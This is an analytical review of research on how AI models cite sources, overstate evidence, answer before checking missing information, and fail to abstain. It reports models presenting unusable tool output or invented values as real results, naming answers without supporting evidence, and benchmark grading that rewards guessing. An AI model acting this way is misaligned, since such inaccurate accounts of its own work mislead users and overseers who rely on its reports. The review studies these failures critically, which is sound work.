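Seo and colleagues compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, on topics including medicine, law, personal finance and programming. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, each model answered every question with its provider's search tool switched on. After discarding citations that they couldn't evaluate, they had 761,495 pairs, each with a cited page and a short passage linked to it, usually two sentences long.

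GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored each pair from 1 to 5 on three dimensions. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

- Fidelity is whether the page supports the text. 30.6% of citations failed.
- Suitability is whether that kind of source is credible enough for the subject. A personal blog scores 1 on medicine but 4 on everyday matters such as cooking. 27.1% failed.
- Alignment is whether the page's purpose fits the question. A sales page cited for a factual question fails. So did 5.1% of all citations.

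Only fidelity measures citation correctness. A page can fully support a claim and still be a poor source, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 cited a fitness app's blog to answer a medical question about exercising after giving blood.

An answer is a poor guide to the fidelity of its citations. All ten models reached the same conclusion when asked how much vitamin A is in a gram of fish oil, but one of GPT-5's three citations failed on fidelity, compared with seven of eight from Perplexity's Sonar. Over the whole set, failure rates ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%.

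| Model | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40.5% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 42.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.3% |

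Models that followed their sources more closely tended to choose worse sources. The rank correlation between the two columns is about -0.85. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions and 5.3% from blogs and social media, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 11.8% and 34.5%. Seo and colleagues attribute most of this to the providers' search systems, because models from the same provider had similar profiles. This similarity also means that the evidence for the trade-off is closer to five independent observations than ten.

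The Claude results may be an artefact. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, Seo and colleagues used the last two sentences of the answer before each citation marker. For Anthropic, they used a field called "cited_text", which Anthropic's documentation describes as an extract from the source, not from the answer. If they used it unmodified, GPT-4o-mini was comparing each page with an extract from the same page, and Claude's citations would have looked faithful whatever its answers contained. The blood-donation example fits this explanation, since the sentence given as Claude's matches one on the fitness blog word for word. Without the two Claude models, the lowest failure rate is 18.0% instead of 12.3%. The trade-off remains, with a rank correlation of about -0.90 among the other eight models.

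Part of the trade-off could also come from the judge. Official sources often present data in tables, and a model that draws a conclusion from a table writes a sentence that the page doesn't contain. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The page gives 146.6 million estimated infections and 921,000 estimated deaths, from which the 99.4% can be calculated. GPT-4o-mini labelled the citation "fabricated", and Seo and colleagues defend the label by arguing that GPT-5 did the calculation itself. The figure is supported by the standard of Rashkin and colleagues, who accept two dates as support for a statement of George Harrison's age. A blog that states its conclusions in plain sentences would rarely cause this problem.

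"Fabricated" is a misleading label because it includes true claims with the wrong citation. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly described the layers of YOLO v1, an image-recognition system, but cited a tutorial that doesn't give those details instead of the original 2016 paper, which does. The citation got the lowest fidelity score, 1, as did 24.5% of all citations.

The cut-off is also odd. Another 6.1% of citations scored 2, for "misattributed" claims that take related material from the page out of context. Seo and colleagues don't count scores of 3 or 4 as failures, though 1.1% of citations scored 3 because the page argued the opposite of the claim, and 7.1% scored 4 because the claim was stronger than the page allowed. They reason that the page at least contains the claim in some form, so a reader could check it. If anything short of full support counted as a failure, the failure rate would be 38.8%.

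GPT-4o-mini agreed well with people, matching the majority of three annotators on 90.5% of 200 fidelity judgments. A larger problem is that the software retrieved only 58.3% of the distinct web addresses, covering 63.2% of citations. It failed most often on forums and social media, so Seo and colleagues call all their failure rates lower bounds. That is plausible for suitability, but they give no good reason to think the missing pages supported their claims less often than the retrieved ones. Taking the two sentences before each citation marker could also make fidelity look worse than it is, if the first sentence came from a different source.

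The paper's abstract reports that up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation, but its introduction puts this at up to 90%. The higher figure matches the results, in which 96.1% of answers from the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast had at least one citation that failed on at least one of the three dimensions. The results are shares of answers, not users, and they count a citation to an unsuitable blog as a failure even when it supports the claim well. On fidelity alone, the share of answers with a failed citation ranged from 35.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.8% for the same version of Grok.

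### Law, medicine and news

In law, a citation to a real case can be worse than none, because a lawyer may rely on the case in court. Magesh and colleagues tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant legal publishers, on just over 200 questions. Each tool gave false or misgrounded answers between 17% and 33% of the time. In one example, Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the current standard for abortion restrictions. The case is real and contains that test, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. A checker that only compared the answer with the text of *Casey* would have missed the error.

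The combined figure doesn't isolate citation failures, since it also includes incorrect answers. It dates from 2024, and the tools have presumably changed since.

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, which uses a model to split medical answers into statements and compare them with the cited pages. In tests of seven models, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search, one of the better models, lacked support.

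The two studies from spring 2026 had more mixed results for medicine. Xu and colleagues found that 94.8% of claims in AI Overviews about health were supported, the highest share of any category they examined, though the sample included only 74 health overviews. Seo and colleagues, however, found that 38.3% of citations in medicine, law and finance together went to unsuitable sources, compared with 21.1% in other subjects.

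News organisations have a direct interest in citation errors, because a bad citation can attribute to them something they never reported. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which followed a smaller BBC study earlier that year, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about current affairs from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, were the most common kind listed and affected 31% of answers, while 20% had major problems with accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

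The 31% includes answers with no attribution, so it is not a rate of incorrect citations. The broadcasters have a stake in how AI companies treat their journalism, and the EBU uses the results to argue for regulation. The October 2025 figures were still the ones in circulation when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported on the EBU's campaign in July.

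### Why the rates differ so much

These studies put the failure rate anywhere from 11% to 90%.

| Study | What it counted | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Atomic claims in AI Overviews | 11.0% |
| Oumi | Atomic claims in AI Overviews | 33% |
| Seo and colleagues | Citations | 30.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Statements, in 2023 | 48.5% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Legal answers, false or misgrounded | 17–33% |
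| EBU | News answers with serious sourcing problems | 31% |
| Wu and colleagues | Medical answers without full support | 50–90% |

Much of the spread in these rates comes from whether a study counts answers or claims, since rates per answer are far higher. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of the claims they checked were unsupported, but 58.1% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Even researchers can mix up the two units. When Xu and colleagues cite the medical study, they give the 50% to 90% as a share of *statements* rather than answers, which makes the models look much worse than Wu and colleagues found them to be.

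Rates per citation leave out every statement that has no citation, so a model that cites rarely but carefully can score well. In the study by Seo and colleagues, 8,069 answers had no citations, so none of them could count as a fidelity failure.

Both studies in the first two rows checked atomic claims in AI Overviews within a few months of each other, so the unit they checked doesn't explain the gap between their results. Oumi compared claims with the linked fragment of each page, whereas Xu and colleagues used the full text. The full page seems the fairer basis for judging whether a source supports a claim, although Oumi's method reflects what a reader sees when reading only the highlighted fragment. The studies also used different questions, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from using fragments.

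Pages that the software can't open are a serious problem for all of these studies. Seo and colleagues excluded these pages. Their fidelity failure rate would have been about 57% if they had counted every citation to an unretrieved page as a failure, and about 19% if they had assumed that all those pages supported their claims. Xu and colleagues kept claims that might have rested on a skipped social media page and marked them unsupported if no other page backed them up.

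Studies also differ in how much support they require. Liu and colleagues required full support for the whole statement, so one unsupported detail made a long sentence fail. If the sentence were split into atomic claims, only the claim with that detail would fail. Xu and colleagues accepted support that takes some inference, while GPT-4o-mini rejected a percentage that readers could easily calculate from the cited page.

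Finally, some questions are harder than others to answer with a citation. Within the AI Overviews study, support ranged from 76.9% of claims on jobs and education to 94.8% on health, excluding weather. Half of the study's searches were about sport, where some page usually states the date or the score. Oumi's questions came from SimpleQA and were designed to be hard. The Stack Exchange questions are often about why something happens or which option is better, and a good answer may combine information from several pages into a sentence that none of them contains.

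## Claims that go further than the evidence

A claim is an overstatement if the evidence is relevant to it but supports only a weaker claim. The claims that scored 4 out of 5 in Seo and colleagues' study are examples.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) breaks a scientific claim into four parts: a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary within which the claim applies, and a status such as "possible", "supported" or "demonstrated". Calibrating a claim means weakening it until the evidence is enough to support it, which can involve changing several parts at once. In the invented migraine trial, the hypothesis is that daltrexine reduces migraine days. A sensible boundary is adults up to 65 with chronic migraine who take it for 12 weeks, and a sensible status is "supported". *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) lists scope, certainty and exclusivity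 among the things a model can overstate. An answer that called daltrexine the *only* drug worth trying would overstate exclusivity.

### Five overstatements from one trial

The trial passage supports each claim in the middle column, but not the one to its right.

| Form | Supported | Overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | In the final month, the daltrexine group averaged two fewer migraine days than the placebo group. | The daltrexine group averaged two fewer migraine days a month than the placebo group. |
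| Wider population | Adults up to 65 with chronic migraine did better on daltrexine than on the placebo. | Adults with migraine did better on daltrexine than on the placebo. |
| Correlation turned into cause | The placebo group had three fewer migraine days in the final month than at the start. | Taking a placebo prevented three migraine days a month. |
| Past result turned into general rule | People taking daltrexine had fewer migraine days than people taking the placebo. | People who take daltrexine have fewer migraine days than people who take a placebo. |
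| Certainty added | Daltrexine may reduce migraine days in adults like those in the trial. | The trial proves that daltrexine reduces migraine days in adults like those in the trial. |

The placebo group improved, but everyone in the trial took a pill, so the passage can't show that the placebo caused the improvement. People often join a trial when their migraines are unusually bad, and many would have improved anyway. A causal claim about daltrexine is better supported, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two groups.

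One short sentence can make several of these changes at once. "Daltrexine prevents migraines" drops the comparison with a placebo, implies that the drug works for everyone, states a general rule and expresses no doubt.

### Summaries of scientific papers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the texts they summarised. These were 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals, and 100 full medical articles. Human coders looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

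- Generics describe a whole category without a quantifier such as "many", as in "parental warmth is protective".
- Present-tense results extend a finding beyond the sample that the researchers studied.
- Recommendations tell readers what to do, where the original only reports a result.

A summary counted as overgeneralised if it had a broad conclusion and the original had none. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table gives the share of the abstracts' summaries that had one, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

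| Model | Plain request | Accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models, with increases in every model except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that this might resemble people's trouble with not thinking about a pink elephant, though they haven't tested the idea. The analysis also didn't control for length, so the instruction might instead have had this effect by producing longer summaries.

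Peters and Chin-Yee also report that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, and they recommend Claude for this work. Claude did better than most models, but by their own counts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still tended to overgeneralize. It broadened the conclusions of 22 abstracts and narrowed those of 2, a split that would very rarely occur by chance.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with people using human summaries of the 100 medical articles from NEJM Journal Watch, written by experts for other experts. These were not significantly broader than the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were "nearly five times more likely" to be broad than the human ones, according to the paper's abstract. That figure is an odds ratio (4.85), which is larger than the ratio of the rates when broad conclusions are common. For example, LLaMA 3.3 70B's odds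 of a broad conclusion were 39 times those of the original abstracts, but its rate was only about four and a half times as high (89% against 20%). Peters and Chin-Yee also point out that human summaries might have compared less well if they had come from university press offices.

The bigger problem is that the coders checked grammatical form, not whether the evidence justified the broader wording. Some of the cases they counted are serious. One abstract reported that either of two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", without mentioning the doses, the duration or the placebo. But the coders also counted a DeepSeek summary as an overgeneralisation for saying that bariatric surgery *is* associated with less cancer among adults with obesity,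 when the abstract said it *was*, and few readers would be misled by that change.

A scientist may mean a generic claim narrowly, but lay readers and a model summarising it may interpret it more broadly. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people one-sentence findings in generic, past-tense and hedged versions. Laypeople rated the generic findings as more generalisable and more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. The researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings.

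Hedges are also becoming rarer in papers themselves. *SciZoom* (2026), a dataset of machine-learning papers, shows that words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8% in abstracts after language models came into wide use, while assertive words such as "prove" held steady. AI-assisted writing could explain the drop, but the timing alone doesn't establish that it did.

### Newer models

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found results in the same direction for newer models, though they used a different measure, so the study isn't a replication. They tested seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if it draws on several pieces of evidence, some of which at least partly support it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants.

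Their software extracts a report's main conclusions and goes through every document it cites. One model collects evidence for each conclusion, and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. On the largest of four question sets, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more ranged from 27% for GPT Sol 5.6 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. It was about half for Claude Opus 5.5.

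Singha Roy and colleagues describe three recurring patterns. Scope expansion roughly corresponds to the wider population in the migraine example, and premature closure roughly corresponds to the added certainty. One report included the claim that an innovation "fundamentally resolves" a problem, although the report's sources show that the method only eases it. The third pattern, unsupported composition, involves more than one source. One report described three techniques that each speed up a model in some settings, and included the claim that together they would keep a very large model fast, which none of the sources had tested.

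These rates are less certain than the study's size suggests. Two people who scored 73 of the conclusions gave the same score only 58% of the time, and one of them agreed with 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable than the rates.

Both models did better when the researchers added instructions about matching claims to evidence. The share scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 26% for GPT Luna 5.6 and from 61% to 44% for Claude Sonnet 5. Luna had little evidence to check its claims against, because it opened only 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise relied on search snippets. These had a median length of 585 characters, which leaves little room for a study's limitations.

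*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether models treat correlation as causation. Each of six scenarios described a correlation (such as lower labour costs at firms that had adopted AI) which another factor (such as firm size) could explain. Four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, gave 480 responses. A response passed if it named a specific alternative explanation. Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of responses passed when the prompt asked for an academic examination, compared with 7% to 18% when it asked for management advice.

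The prompts partly explain this contrast, because the academic version told the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", which comes close to asking for the caveat. A response can also fail without making a false causal claim, since a vague warning to "consider carefully" counts as a failure. But the advice results are striking even without the comparison. In the five scenarios where the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, only 1 of 200 responses named an alternative explanation. After a one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships, 73% to 100% of all the advice responses passed. The models could evidently find the problem but didn't raise it when the user seemed to want a plan.

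### Claims about the user

A chatbot that remembers its users has to draw conclusions about them from very little. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users. A user might be a software engineer who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over a coffee. The models then did six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four categories:

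| Category | Meaning | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Takes one common-sense step from it | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | Relies on what people in the user's occupation or group are like | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the three facts | 31.1% |

Sun and colleagues call the last two categories over-inference. The rate ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, and depended heavily on the task. It was 27% for the gift, 48% for a letter of recommendation and 58% for the apartment. Some guesses in the gift task are reasonable, since a climber might well like a chalk bag. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

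They argue that this differs from factual hallucination, which they define as asserting false facts about the world. Over-inference is asserting something about a *person* that the evidence doesn't support, even if it is true. Each fictional user had a hidden profile, but a correct guess about the apartment still counted as over-inference because the model had no evidence for it. The distinction holds only if hallucinations must be false, and Maynez and colleagues' definition allows them to be true.

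Only the stereotypes, a quarter of the over-inferences, clearly overstate real evidence. Someone's job is at least weak evidence about their home, whereas a fabricated claim has no evidence behind it. The tasks also encourage invention, because a person's job, hobby and cat aren't enough to describe their apartment. And the measure seems to give little credit for hedging, since one of the paper's examples of a stereotype is that a software engineer's apartment "probably" has a modern, functional design.

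The models did much better when asked to list everything they could infer from the three facts and link it to evidence. They made incorrect inferences only 0.7% to 4.6% of the time, according to the same judge. As in Okumura's experiment, the failure appeared mainly when the user had asked for something else.

### Writing out the missing premise

It is easier to argue about an overstatement when someone has written down the step that it skips. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, developed a way to do this for health misinformation that cites real studies. They start from an accurate premise, meaning something that the study did find. They then look for context elsewhere in the study that exposes a gap between this finding and the claim. For each gap, they write the false assumption that would close it and name the fallacy. In their notation, the argument has the form

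{accurate premise, false premise 1, false premise 2, …} ⇒ claim

where ⇒ means strong support, not necessarily entailment. One of their examples is the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures Covid-19.

1. The accurate premise is that chloroquine reduced infection with a coronavirus in the cited study.
2. The study didn't test people. To reach the claim, a reader has to assume that what holds for part of a patient, such as some cells, holds for the whole patient. This is the fallacy of composition.
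3. The study used SARS-CoV-1, a different virus from the one that causes Covid-19. The reader also has to assume that the two viruses respond to the drug in the same way. This is false equivalence.

Even together, the two assumptions don't quite establish the claim, because chloroquine is a different drug from hydroxychloroquine and reducing infection is not the same as curing the disease. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstructions are incomplete, because they included only the errors that fact-checkers had pointed out.

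Each false premise is a bad warrant in Toulmin's sense. The method works just as well on a model's answer. To get from the migraine trial to "daltrexine reduces migraine days in people with migraine", a reader has to assume that occasional migraine responds like chronic migraine. The nearest label in MISSCI is the biased sample fallacy, but the written assumption is more useful because a neurologist could say whether it is true.

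The labels are also hard to apply consistently. Glockner and colleagues reconstructed 184 arguments with 435 gaps, and their annotators agreed only moderately on which fallacy filled a gap (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4 named an accepted fallacy for at most 32% of the gaps when it had to work out the false premise itself, and 77% when it was given the premise. Today's models would presumably do better. Because every claim in the dataset is misinformation, it can't show whether a model would wrongly find fallacies in sound arguments.

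### When an inference is legitimate

A model that never went beyond its sources would be of little use. A 50-year-old with chronic migraine who asks about daltrexine wants to know what it might do for her, not just what it did for 60 other people. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generalising is essential to science when the evidence warrants it, and that the public reasonably wants to know what a result means now. In a blog post about their study, *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that what counts as a mistake depends on what summaries are for. Models can also err in the other direction. *CalBrief* (2026), a small test of how models rate the strength of scientific findings, found them too conservative, mostly because of the larger set of labels they had to choose from.

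The objection is a good defence of advice but a poor defence of summaries, which are supposed to report what a paper's authors concluded.

Advice can legitimately go beyond a source if the source supports the starting point, an informed reader would accept the rule that leads from there to the conclusion, and nothing else in the available evidence undercuts that rule. The conclusion also has to be as tentative as the rule. For the 50-year-old, the starting point is the two-day difference between the groups, and the rule is that a drug tends to have similar effects in similar patients. She fits the description of the people in the trial, so it is fair to conclude that daltrexine may help her. The rule supports that conclusion much less strongly for a man who has two migraine days a month. The people in the trial began with 16, and he can't lose two days a month unless the drug stops his migraines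 completely.

Sun and colleagues argue that eliminating over-inference "would mean eliminating personalization", because about three quarters of the claims in their study weren't grounded. But by their own categories, removing the stereotypes and fabrications would still leave 58% of the claims, and more than half of those are reasonable inferences.

Even a legitimate inference can mislead a reader who mistakes it for a claim made in the source. Adding "may" doesn't solve this. Peters and Chin-Yee found that overgeneralised summaries often contained words like "may" and "suggests". In "Daltrexine may help people with migraine", the "may" expresses doubt about whether the drug works, but the population is still too broad, and a reader would assume that the claim came from the trial report.

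To mark an inference properly, a model has to show where the source stops, which evidence the inference starts from and what it assumes. Sun and colleagues similarly propose tagging each item in a chatbot's memory as stated by the user, inferred by the model from linked evidence, or generated by the model without evidence. In a small pilot, GPT-5.5 recorded that a user had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept the entry when the user later described visiting a big city for the first time. The prompt had told the models to retain earlier attributes, which made such errors more likely. But tagging the entry as an inference would at least have shown that it might need rechecking.

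For the 50-year-old, an answer that separates evidence from inference could report the trial's result over 12 weeks against placebo, then add, "The trial doesn't cover your case, but I'd expect a similar benefit if your migraines are chronic and you have no other condition that affects treatment." This is longer than "daltrexine reduces migraine days", but it gives her doctor assumptions to check.

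## Answers given before the evidence settles the question

Evidence is insufficient to answer a question if it leaves open possibilities that would make different answers correct. The daltrexine trial is insufficient for the user who asked about her 70-year-old father, because its results are consistent with the drug either working or not working at his age. An answer given on insufficient evidence is premature, even if it turns out to be right.

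A premature answer is often also an overstatement, but weakening it to "it may help" doesn't make it much more useful to the user, who still needs the missing fact. A model with a search tool can often look for that fact.

The definition is too strict if every possibility counts, because even good evidence, such as Harry's birth in Bermuda, leaves some open. A usable test has to specify which possibilities matter.

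### A test that doesn't need the answer

Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gets around this by using small artificial tables in which the possibilities are easy to list. In one kind of table, a candidate qualifies only if all the required fields say YES. The model should name a candidate if exactly one qualifies, and otherwise answer that nothing is established. One field has no value, and the prompt explains that this means unknown, not false. In one case, three of the five candidates were out of the running, which left these two:

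| Candidate | First field | Second field | Third field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas | YES | YES | YES |
| Emma | YES | not supplied | YES |

A program tries every legal value for the missing entry. If Emma's missing value is NO, only Lucas qualifies, but if it is YES, two people qualify and the model shouldn't name anyone. The table is insufficient because the correct answer depends on the missing value. If Emma had a NO in her first field, Lucas would be the correct answer either way.

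The program flags a response that names a candidate while the missing value could still change the correct answer. It never looks up that value, so it can flag a premature answer before anyone knows whether the answer is right.

This works because the table shows where a value is missing and the field has only a few allowed values. Ordinary documents don't list what they omit, so to apply the test to the daltrexine passage, someone would first have to realise that age might matter.

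### Answering without checking

Bronder's prompt also forbade assumptions, gave the exact location of the missing value and allowed one tool call to retrieve it. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, received 256 such prompts twice each. It made the call in 469 of the 512 responses, and four others hit the length limit. In the remaining 39 it answered without checking, and 33 of those answers (85%, or 6.4% of all responses) named a candidate prematurely.

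Lucas and Emma come from one of the 33. Qwen's written reasoning included the point that a YES for Emma would create a second qualifier. It then excluded Emma on the grounds that she couldn't be confirmed, and Qwen answered "Lucas".

Bronder then restored each of the 33 conversations to the point just after the premature answer and continued it three times, each time with a different tool reply. The replies had the same length and differed by a single character, a code that the prompt had explained.

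| Tool reply | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| A value that ruled out the answer | 33 of 33 |
| A value that supported the answer | 0 of 33 |
| No value | 0 of 33 |

The codes changed meaning from prompt to prompt, so Qwen can't simply have been reacting to a particular letter. It could evidently use the missing value once that was supplied, and an extra turn without the value made no difference. In the last row, Qwen still named a candidate every time after seeing a check come back empty, which is a failure in its own right.

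Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, made the tool call in all 512 of its responses, so it never answered prematurely. Bronder didn't test Gemma on complete tables, so this result doesn't show whether Gemma makes the call only when the evidence is insufficient or makes it every time.

### Right by luck

In a separate test, Qwen received 64 tables with a decisive gap and answered prematurely on 21 of them. Ten of these answers were wrong and 11 were right.

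| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 43 | 0 |
| Unsupported | 11 | 10 |

Qwen's accuracy was 84% (54 of 64), but only 67% of its answers (43 of 64) had support. The other 11 correct answers were lucky, but an accuracy score counts them the same as supported ones because it compares each answer only with the hidden value. Nothing Qwen had seen distinguished these 11 from its 10 errors. Whether each of these 21 answers was correct depended on which value Bronder had hidden. If all the hidden values had happened to match Qwen's answers, its accuracy would have been 100%, even though the same 21 answers would still have been unsupported.

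Bronder also used the test as an automatic check. Whenever it flagged an answer, a program fetched the missing value and gave it to Qwen, which took 21 extra calls in total. Qwen corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 that had been right by luck, which now had support. A check that flagged only wrong answers would have needed the right answers in advance.

These results come from two small models run on one independent researcher's computer, on two families of synthetic tasks, and the raw data are not yet public. The rates are weak evidence of how often models answer prematurely in ordinary use. Qwen did so in 33% of cases in the 64-case test, about five times the rate in the larger experiment, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the details of the task. Chance also has a large effect, since 29 of the 31 prompts that produced a premature answer did so on only one of the two attempts.

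### When a tool returns nothing usable

A model can also call the right tool and get no usable result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, such as a request for a bank account balance. The model had to call a tool to answer, and the tool always failed in one of eight ways. In two of these, the tool returned an error, and in the other six it reported success but the value was unusable.

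The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 questions that the tool was meant to answer. Sethi and colleagues call a response dishonest if it presents a value without a warning or declines for a false reason, such as being unable to access account balances. The rates below are for a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

| Status reported | What went wrong | Dishonest responses |
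|---|---|---|
| Error | Server error | 0.0% |
| Error | Timeout | 0.0% |
| Success | "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Success | Unreadable characters in place of the value | 23.3% |
| Success | Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Success | The needed field was missing | 14.0% |
| Success | Empty result | 8.1% |
| Success | Reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |

Almost all of the dishonest responses presented a value, but the model hadn't necessarily invented it. Fabrication includes both repeating what the tool returned, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!", and making up a balance of $4,182.30. The rates are highest where the tool returned something the model could repeat and much lower where it returned nothing, so much of the 45.3% may be repeated placeholders. A customer would see that "[REDACTED]" isn't a balance, but a program reading the answer might not. Invented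 figures are harder to catch and probably rarer than the 45.3% rate implies.

Even so, none of the 172 responses to a reported error was dishonest, a striking contrast with the responses to false successes. Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model reports a failure honestly when it is told about it, and that problems arise when it has to detect the failure itself. This can't fully explain premature answers, because Qwen sometimes answered even though Bronder's prompts explicitly labelled the gap.

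Prompts may also leave the model without an obvious alternative to answering. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine software frameworks for building AI agents and found that none specified what to do when a tool fails. When they added an instruction to print a retrieval status of "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%.

This study used simulated tools. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was from the same family as the model it judged and was validated on only 30 responses.

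### Questions that nobody could answer

Bronder relates this work to two earlier projects on when a model has too little information to answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concerns retrieval-augmented generation. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, when the owner hasn't stated the dog's weight. The researchers made some of the maths and science questions from solvable problems by deleting everything before the final question.

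One study tested 20 models and used another model to judge whether each response abstained from answering. Asking for the missing information or pointing out the gap counted as abstaining. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, although they solved more of the answerable problems. Their reasoning often expressed uncertainty that was absent from the final answer.

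The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now obsolete, and the judge was right on only 88% of a hand-checked sample. The benchmark also includes questions where the evidence may be sufficient. For example, if a question rests on a false premise, the model may have all the information it needs to correct that premise.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports similar results from a newer, narrower test, in which six models received 6,069 images, each with an instruction for a robot. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases when the object in the instruction was missing, but in only 2.6% when it was unclear which object the instruction meant. In the GPT 5.4 family, more reasoning made the models abstain less often.

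Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, tested three small Qwen3 models on problems that included parts of AbstentionBench. The models solved 85% to 92% of the answerable problems but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. In one problem, a payphone's rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the initial rate needed to work out the price of a 36-minute call is missing. The models would typically notice this, assume a rate and give an exact price. Even when the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning explicitly identified a missing premise, the model still invented an answer more than 40% of the time.

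Li and Gu then trained that model on the payphone problem alone, for ten small updates, to behave as it does when instructed to abstain on unanswerable questions. Its abstention rate on unanswerable problems rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. When they trained it on the same problem with the missing rate restored, abstention didn't improve. The model can hardly have learned to spot gaps in history and science questions from one payphone problem, so it probably had the ability already.

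### Does grading reward guessing?

If models can often recognise a gap, something else must explain why they still answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare them to students in an exam. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so guessing beats abstaining whenever *p* is above 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who select and tune models by such scores will favour models that guess.

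Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a model will get some facts wrong after its initial training even if the training text contains no errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on these, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this. A model that can search still has an incentive to guess, since a guess scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing.

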